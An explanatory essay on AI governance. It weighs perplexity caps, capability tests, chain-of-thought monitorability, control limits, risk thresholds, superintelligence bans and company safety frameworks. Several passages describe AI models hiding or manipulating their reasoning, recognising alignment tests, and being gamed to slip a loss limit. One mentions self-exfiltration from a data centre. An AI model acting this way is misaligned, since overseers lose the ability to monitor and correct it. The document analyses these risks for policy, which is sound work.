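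Loss per token also depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same file of 1,000 characters. Company A cuts it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 nats per token, or 225 in total. Company B cuts it into 350 tokens and has a loss of 0.70 per token, or 245 in total. Company B has the lower loss per token, but its model is worse at predicting the file. Davidmanheim says this problem affects any simple comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard, and in this example it only requires dividing the total loss by the number of characters. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes another way to control for these differences. The companies would still need to agree on one method or let someone impose it.

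OpenAI had a good reason to use private code, since a model can memorise a public test. But a company with a private test set decides which files to include and when to replace them, and nobody outside can repeat the measurement. If a limit were set at 0.70, the company could switch to a harder sample and report 0.74 for the same model. Anthropic has now released its own curve, but its chief science officer warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

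In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could easily make a shared dataset. That body would have to keep the text secret, replace it if it leaked, and have enough access to the companies' models to run the test itself.

A shared text wouldn't stop every trick. Companies normally try to lower their models' loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it without making the models less useful. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would notice this example, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly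 to check for hidden abilities.

### What prediction quality leaves out

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for solving problems and behaving as they want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's data, loss also improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models became much more capable in that time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction.

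Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Across 19 reasoning models, he calculated how fast scores on a broad capability index rose when perplexity stayed the same. They rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. That is 52 percent as fast, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress at best. It could slow progress less than that because, as Kaplan objects, the cap would push companies to put more money and talent into reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

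Loss also can't fall to zero, because some of any text is impossible to predict. Nobody knows how low it can go, so the same fall in loss could be a large advance or a modest one. If the minimum is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss that a better model could still avoid. If the minimum is 0.30, the same fall removes only about a sixth.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held. If the limit then loosened or a company broke it, the company could use them all at once and quickly return to something close to the old trend. They therefore want to restrict research on pretraining methods too, which would be much harder to check than a loss score.

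### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people worry about. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into a hospital's network or do a month of AI research, and count how often it succeeds, instead of having to interpret a loss of 0.70.

Tests become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI, a research group, says that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, within one to three years. Once two models score 98 and 99 out of 100, it is hard to tell from the test which is more capable. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one index, which Ivanov used. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Harder tests take longer to make. Comparing a model with people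 on month-long tasks may require paying people to work for a month on each one.

Test scores can make models look better than they are. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reports that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code fixes that passed one well-known test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on test results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam was criticising the extrapolations as much as the tests, but a company could use the same gap to argue that a capability threshold had stopped its work too early.

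The opposite mistake, underestimating a model's abilities, is more dangerous. A model may fail a test because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities on three of four measures. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch thinks those restrictions may explain the result. Whoever sets a test's conditions can therefore strongly influence whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold.

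Tests also cover only the abilities someone thought to look for, and most results come after the company has trained the model and can already use it. Loss has the advantage here because it can fall during training even if nobody has guessed what the new ability will be.

### Monitorability as a first condition

A limit can also depend on how well people can control AI, whereas the other measures describe how powerful it is. Pachocki suggests holding a first limit until developers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

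A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. A person or another AI can read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. In "An Alien Mind", Pachocki says this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers must supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warned in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

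Monitorability makes sense as a first condition because other safety evidence depends on it. A model may behave well in every test because it is safe, or because it has recognised that it is being tested. METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or a temptation looks like a trap. Evaluators who can follow a model's reasoning are more likely to notice when it has recognised a test.

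Pachocki's wording would let developers meet the milestone with a new monitor that barely works, so a usable condition needs a number. Evaluators might plant 300 examples of bad behaviour and require the monitor to catch every one. Even a perfect result wouldn't prove much, because a monitor that misses 1 percent of such cases still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300, and real misbehaviour may look nothing like the planted examples. False alarms matter too. If a company's AI agents take ten million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 10,000 false alerts to check each day.

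Results can also go out of date quickly. METR researchers found that a little extra training in following instructions raised the average rate at which four models could control what they wrote in their reasoning from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. A monitor that works on today's model may fail on the next one, or on the same model after an update. A safeguard condition has to specify the model it applies to, and it works best alongside a measure for deciding when to test again, such as compute or loss. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, applying the condition honestly would mean a long halt.

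### Limiting control instead of intelligence

Some critics think all of these limits restrict the wrong thing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that rules should restrict what an AI system may do and what it can find out. A less intelligent system with the passwords to a power grid can do more damage than a highly intelligent one that can't act.

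He scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and adds up three routes to real-world impact:

impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

A system with intelligence 1, knowledge 0.5 and control 0.2 scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.40. Halving its intelligence lowers the score only to 0.35, but halving its control lowers it to 0.20. The example explains Luuk's view clearly but isn't evidence for it, because the result follows from how he built the formula, with control in every term and intelligence in only one.

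In his simulations, an AI agent looks for useful ideas among useless ones. A more intelligent agent chooses better, but testing an idea takes the same time for every agent. An agent that picks the best idea 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, can never be more than nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. In a digital setting, the advantage was 8.6-fold, but it fell to 2.8-fold when some steps required slow outside permission. In a physical setting, where each test took 100 times as long, even an agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

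So compulsory approvals and slow experiments can hold back even a very intelligent system if it can't get around them. The model leaves out some ways a smarter system could do so, such as designing an experiment that answers ten questions at once or persuading an official to approve a request. Luuk reasonably defines hacking as a gain in control, but this means that intelligence can produce the control he wants to restrict. Pachocki says AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems.

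Luuk acknowledges that his argument is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are quick. Much of AI research is purely digital, so his approach offers the least protection against recursive self-improvement. He recommends forcing important actions to go through slow physical steps. Limits on what a model knows have a similar weakness, because withholding a dangerous recipe helps only until the model can work it out. In mathematics, models already find answers that no person knew.

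Restrictions on control are still worth having at every level of ability and can prevent harm from systems far below any capability threshold. But they depend on whoever is running the model to keep them in place. A company can widen a model's permissions in an afternoon, and a thief who copies the model can ignore the restrictions.

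## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and who must prove safety

Suppose the leading companies agreed on a measure, and one of them wanted to train a model that would go past the agreed point. Whether to let it depends partly on how likely the model is to cause a disaster, which is a question of fact. It also depends on how much risk a company may impose on other people, and for what benefit, which is a question of values. Two people could agree that a training run has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and still disagree about allowing it, because one thinks the cures it might bring are worth the risk.

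Knowing about AI helps people establish the facts, but it gives them no special claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, engineers could estimate how often the sea would reach a given height. But choosing the height of the dykes was a political decision, because every extra metre cost money that the Dutch could have spent on something else.

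### Where expertise runs out

Experts disagree widely even about how likely a catastrophe is. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control above 90 percent if companies are allowed to launch superintelligence without first showing that it is safe. The two men were answering slightly different questions, though, and Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously.

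Tegmark based his estimate partly on a calculation he did with three students. They modelled a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones step by step. He said the plan failed 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That is a reason to distrust the plan, but it is weak evidence about methods that researchers haven't invented yet.

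Much of the disagreement is about how companies and societies behave, which a historian of industrial accidents might judge better than someone who trains models. Ball suspects that a leading company whose model seemed able to overthrow the US government would not release it, and would probably call the government instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. Ball also thinks that forecasters picture AI as a meteor about to hit a society that stands still, when people would adapt.

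Testing can't show that the risk from superintelligence is acceptably low, as it can for machine parts. If a part never fails in 3 million independent trials, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in a million. Nobody can launch superintelligence 3 million times, and the first failure might make further trials impossible.

### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

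Aircraft regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The training firm Sassofia (2024) explains that such a failure is not expected to happen even once in the working life of all aircraft of that type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness shows where the billion comes from. Engineers start with a target of less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They assume that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divide the target among them:

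(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Aviation regulators based their original safety target on accident records and a decision that new designs should be no worse than old ones. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a catastrophic accident, and limited each to one per billion flight hours. The total risk depends on that round number. If 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, one kind of failure at the permitted rate would cause 0.12 accidents on average, but 100 kinds would cause 12. AI has no comparable accident record, and nobody has a complete list of the ways in which superintelligence could go wrong.

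Aviation regulators also accept other evidence of safety when a probability cannot be calculated. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, states that nobody can determine the probability of a cabin evacuation because so many things can lead to one. For evacuation equipment, the agency therefore accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of the usual analysis. An AI regulator could similarly require a tested way to shut a system down, even if nobody could calculate the chance of needing it.

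British regulators sort the risks of nuclear power into bands. They normally consider a risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. They consider it broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million a year. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further cut would cost grossly more than it was worth. The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* explained this approach after the inspector at a public inquiry into a new reactor asked for published guidelines and said that public opinion should underlie them. Companies then calculate the risks. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for a new British reactor design, compares the calculated risks with the official targets.

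Tegmark says that reactor builders must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they may start building, and he wants AI companies to meet quantitative standards too. The reactor figure matches the upper British limit, but the two measure very different dangers.

| Figure | What has that chance of happening |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One particular catastrophic failure on one aircraft |
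| 1 in 10,000 a year (British upper limit) | The death of a given member of the public |
| 1 in a million a year (British lower limit) | The death of a given member of the public |
| 1 in 10,000 a year (Tegmark's example) | A meltdown at one reactor |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths. If 400 reactors each had a meltdown risk exactly equal to Tegmark's figure, the world could expect a meltdown about every 25 years. People might accept that rate for meltdowns but not for human extinction.

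The consultation draft of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) has a more useful idea for AI: it would let inspectors concentrate mainly on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For example, if nobody knows how likely a tank is to leak, an inspector can still check how much poison it holds. For superintelligence, this would mean giving most weight to the worst a system could do and less to disputed estimates of how likely that is.

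### Applying the figures to everyone alive

Superintelligence could put all 8.2 billion people at risk from the same event. An annual extinction risk of one in a million sounds tiny, and British regulators would find it broadly acceptable as a risk to one person. For everyone together it means

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 expected deaths a year,

or about five times the number of people who die on British roads. A single 1 percent risk of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, nearly the population of Germany.

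These are averages, but the deaths would all occur in a single year, when everyone would die. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and airlines fix the other planes, but after extinction nobody would be left to learn from it.

Nuclear regulators apply stricter limits to accidents that kill many people at once. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2014 principles set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more. Tightening that limit in proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit for extinction of about 1 in 8 trillion a year. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, so anyone who wants a usable limit for superintelligence will have to choose one rather than take it from nuclear regulation.

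Expected deaths also leave out who takes the risk and who gains from it. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip, but a farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot would face the same extinction risk as an AI company's shareholders and receive much less of the profit. The total also excludes future generations, and a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would add nothing to it. Expected deaths should also be weighed against the deaths from disease that superintelligence might prevent, as in Bostrom's calculations about waiting.

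A precise figure for expected deaths can rest on a very imprecise probability. Suppose we treat Ball's 0.01 percent and Tegmark's 90 percent as estimates of the chance that everyone dies, although neither man quite said that. Their ordinary average is 45 percent, which gives 3.7 billion expected deaths. Their geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 0.95 percent and gives 78 million. The choice of averaging method alone changes the answer 47-fold.

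### Why companies use capability thresholds instead

A risk threshold is a stated combination of likelihood and severity of harm above which nobody may go ahead. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, based on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the ones that companies had published for hacking. A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Microsoft looked for "meaningful uplift" to attackers with little skill. The start-up Magic set a more exact threshold, which a model reaches if it makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta started from harmful outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, and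 worked back to the abilities they would require.

Companies have a practical reason for this. They can test a model's hacking skill in their own offices, but the likelihood of a disaster also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how well the safeguards hold and how quickly victims repair their systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards don't help much, because their drafters had narrower systems in mind.

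A capability threshold can hide large differences in risk. Suppose a model gives each determined attacker a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safeguards let five attackers through, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5 percent. If they let 500 through, it is over 99 percent. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues propose joining the pieces in a Bayesian network, a map of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. Their example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. Phishing happens everyday, so analysts have plenty of data for estimating how AI changes the number of messages, how convincing they look and how many the filters stop. There would be far less data for loss of control, and the most important probabilities would still be guesses.

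Capability thresholds also hide the judgement about values. A company that promises to stop at a certain level of hacking skill has accepted some chance of harm below that level, but it hasn't said how high a chance, so outsiders can't dispute it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before it analyses any particular danger. A company that sets its criteria afterwards can fit them to the model it has just built.

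A threshold also has to cover cases where the evidence is unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), by Bilge and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI. That finding would stop the work if the company had to prove that the model lacks these capabilities, but not if someone else had to prove that the model has them.

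### Who has to prove what

Tegmark wants AI companies to have to prove their products are safe, as drug companies do. The companies would measure the benefits and harms, and independent experts with no money at stake would decide whether the harms were small enough. His main example is thalidomide, which he wrongly said harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is around 10,000 worldwide, and Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept the drug off the US market at the time by delaying its approval. The correct history supports his case better, because the United States escaped most of the harm by making the company prove safety first.

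Britain puts nuclear operators in the same position. Nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence, and ONR says the system "places the onus on the duty holder" to justify its activities. The operator has to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe, and identify what it is uncertain about.

Ball objects that nobody can prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks Boeing for positive claims about parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone can write a list of such claims for a system that might do both legal work and biology. This is a serious problem for any regulator that wants to approve a model for every use, but less serious for a few specific claims, such as that a model can't copy itself out of a data centre during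 a test.

Deciding who must prove safety doesn't settle how strong the proof must be. Criminal and civil courts can both put the burden of proof on the accuser, but criminal courts demand much stronger evidence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt want companies to prove safety, and think that merely probable confidence is not enough when so much is at stake. They also argue that a self-improving superintelligence is impossible to control. Together, these views amount to a permanent ban, because no company could ever meet the standard. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, but he would accept a very low risk rather than require zero. A company might meet that standard, but someone has to decide what "very low" means.

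Ball would rather base the rules on experience. Companies release products, courts make them pay for the harm they cause, and standards develop from what went wrong. He told Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He concedes that this doesn't work for the worst risks. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, and the developer was worth $1 trillion, the victims could recover at most 1% of their losses.

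Ball has changed his mind on evidence before. In 2024 he opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks because he wasn't convinced that bigger models would become dangerous. Then OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, and its progress in biology and hacking persuaded him that some targeted regulation was necessary. He supported a narrower bill the following year. To him, the people who feared harm had met their burden of proof without a disaster. But that took about a year, and it depended on a worrying model appearing well before any catastrophic one did.

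He opposes licensing largely because he thinks established industries could use a licensing body to block models that threatened jobs or profits, and claim they were doing so for safety. He said he wouldn't be worried if the Supreme Court only had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. Tegmark would be happy to start with one requirement, a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. The two are closer on this narrow question than their estimates of the risk of doom suggest, but they didn't agree on what number a model would need to pass.

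### Building under limits

OpenAI's proposal would loosen limits as safeguards improve, and it assumes that development should continue. Altman and Brockman say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reaches a similar position but puts more emphasis on the speed of development. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks that not building AI would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants companies to slow down and give safety work time to catch up.

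This approach lets people learn from existing systems without having to define superintelligence in advance. Its weakness is that the work continues unless someone stops it. Each step brings the company more revenue and more customers who depend on the product, which makes the next step harder to refuse. A company that fails to show adequate safeguards can also argue that the standard was unreasonable, even though it may well have set that standard itself.

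### Prohibiting superintelligence first

The other approach starts with prohibition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The first condition mostly concerns the question of fact, and the second the question of values.

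The institute had also organised a letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 Statement has no expiry date and does not cover ordinary AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell's description is a little too mild, because the signatories did ask for a prohibition, even if a company could in principle end it by meeting the conditions.

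People signed for different reasons. According to Tegmark, loss of control mattered most to Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. This breadth helps a campaign but could divide it later, because proof that superintelligence was controllable might satisfy Mullen but not someone who thinks building it is an affront to human dignity.

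In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks how governments could "close the Gates" to AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. He argues that such systems would absorb power rather than grant it to their builders, so no country gains by building them first. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, defined as crisply as possible, but only manage the powerful general systems that already exist. Most of the prohibition would have to be international, because a developer could escape a local ban by moving. Aguirre thinks a ban is feasible because the training runs are so large and expensive that not doing them is, in a sense, easy.

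In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act before another warning shot. His earlier article, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), uses the ozone hole as a precedent for countries quickly uniting against a shared threat. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and manufacturers could make refrigerators with other chemicals. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have to persuade governments before the damage occurs and show that more limited AI is a good enough substitute.

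Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is pointless to argue about whose values a superintelligence would follow, as critics often do, because nobody can yet put any chosen values into an AI. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare superintelligence to a suicide button, which people who disagree about religion and politics can still agree not to press. They warn that treating superintelligence as a prize encourages countries to race for it.

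Their argument is strong if building superintelligence soon would almost certainly kill everyone. But if the chance of that is 5 percent, the other 95 percent includes futures in which someone controls it, and people have good reason to care who. Who controls it would also matter under a ban, because a body strong enough to stop every other developer would be well placed to build superintelligence itself.

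Politicians have started to disagree over whether to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced legislation in September to ban it permanently and pause advanced AI. In Britain, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government said it was not the right approach. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 falls between these positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

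### The case against prohibition

Governments can and do ban things that don't exist. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a human being. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

Deciding what the ban covers is harder, because superintelligence has no clear definition like the biological one for cloning. Ball thinks any legal definition would catch useful systems. He imagines an AI that has largely solved mathematics and is a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive, yet poses none of the dangers that Tegmark fears. Frontier models have already moved some way towards that description. In practice, he says, legislators would ban whichever model was two generations ahead. Tegmark would leave the word "superintelligence" out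 of the law and list the harms that companies must show they can prevent. That avoids the problem of definition, but it turns the ban into the kind of licensing system that Ball also opposes.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Ball doubts that countries would cooperate, and a failed ban might hold back only the developers who obeyed it. Suppose a careful company has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If a successful ban removes the risk and a failed one leaves only the careless company building the technology, the ban needs more than a 75 percent chance of holding to make the world safer. If the careful company's risk is instead 15 percent, the ban needs only more than a 25 percent chance. So people who trust the leading developers will demand a much more reliable ban than people who don't.

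The calculation assumes that a failed ban wouldn't slow the careless company at all, which is probably too pessimistic. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, and researchers have drafted a treaty on that basis. Tegmark adds that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Statement. But a government that wants to avoid catastrophe could still misjudge how close its own project is to causing one.

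A ban would also deny people the benefits of superintelligence for as long as it lasted. Tegmark thinks controllable tools could provide much of that benefit in the meantime. He mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps with drug discovery, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. If he is right, only the loss of the extra benefit superintelligence would bring beyond such tools should count against a ban, and nobody knows how large that benefit is. The distinction between a very good research tool and a superintelligence may also be hard to maintain once the tool can do most of a scientist's job.

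### Who would declare the conditions met

A conditional ban needs someone to judge when it should end, while a permanent ban doesn't, although a later legislature could still repeal it. The Statement's organisers didn't name a judge, and Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. He expects public agreement to come before the legal details, as it did with child labour, which people agreed was wrong before lawyers had defined "child" or "labour". That is a reasonable way to begin a campaign, but a government that adopted the policy would have to decide who the judge should be.

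"Broad scientific consensus" could mean many things. Suppose a panel asks 1,000 researchers for the risk of catastrophe, and 900 say it is below 1 percent while the other 100 say 50 percent. Ninety percent agreement could count as a broad consensus, but the average estimate is still at least 5 percent because the minority's figure is so high. The panel would need a rule for such a split. It would also have to decide whether researchers employed by AI companies may vote and what level of risk counts as "safely". The last is a question of values, even though the condition looks scientific.

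Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said "never", but the condition "until proven safe" troubled him because researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do that. The group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world and would also produce most of the evidence for lifting the ban. Outsiders would need enough access to repeat its tests, and someone with no stake in the project would have to judge the results.

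Public consent raises questions about which public counts and how to measure consent. Whatever the method, a scientific panel could estimate the likelihood of disaster while a body that answers to the public decides how much is tolerable. The ban would stay in place unless both conditions were met. The public body should set its limit before the panel reports. Otherwise, both the body and company lobbyists will know which companies each possible limit would let through.

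## Letting AI companies decide

AI companies currently estimate how dangerous their next model is and decide how much danger to accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do this under a published safety framework, which lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards it promises to add when a model has them.

### How a company limits itself

The three frameworks share a basic procedure. Staff test a model for abilities such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as tighter security against theft or filters that block certain answers. An internal group reviews the evidence, and executives, sometimes with the board, decide whether to continue.

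The companies differ over who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leave approval to internal councils.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the board and the trust must approve going ahead if the company's reasoning relies partly on marginal risk, the danger its own model adds to what other developers already create.

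| Framework | Who makes the final decision | Who can change the rule | What the company may do if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Executives, with the board and trust in some cases | The board, after consulting the trust | Argue that its own model adds little risk |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, whom the board may overrule | The same people, by the same process | Lower its requirements, if it says so publicly |
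| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Google DeepMind | Reconsider whether to follow the framework |

Judging a model by its marginal risk can make a dangerous situation look acceptable. Suppose criminals can already use one company's poorly safeguarded model, which creates a 10 percent chance of a disastrous cyberattack this year. A second model of similar ability might raise that chance only to 10.5 percent, and a third to 11 percent. Each new developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of half a percentage point, while the public faces the full 11 percent.

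Companies also rewrite their frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its framework in February, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. Some changes were small, some gave the trust more power, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so readers can compare versions. But the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models. Under version 3, as GovAI notes, Anthropic can report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

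Anthropic does keep some of its promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February, of building an automated system that finds holes in its defences against biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished the system in October, almost three months early. It now plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But nobody outside the company could make it stop training models for missing either deadline.

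### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

All three frameworks allow the company to respond to less careful rivals. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is meant to address that problem by setting the same limits for every leading developer.

Altman and Brockman believe AI should give people more power and keep them in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They derive two principles from this belief: there should be evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and sufficient safeguards should be demonstrated before AI reaches each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

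They consider AI from a commercial, a national and a human perspective. The first two mostly give reasons to build more of it, since companies compete for customers and countries want the most capable systems for their security. They support a limit because they are concerned about human control. Constantin quotes them as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

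The proposal sets no starting number, assigns no one to check compliance and includes no penalty. It also leaves open who judges whether safeguards are sufficient, who decides that human abilities have grown enough to loosen a limit, and what happens if a developer refuses to join. If the companies settle these questions among themselves, they will go against OpenAI's principles. In April OpenAI wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes "and not just made by AI labs".

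A joint standards body might fill some of the gaps. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to launch one in late 2026 or early 2027. They disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Either way, the companies would be choosing, and probably paying, whoever tests their models.

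### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends less on agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure pushes its rivals to copy it. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

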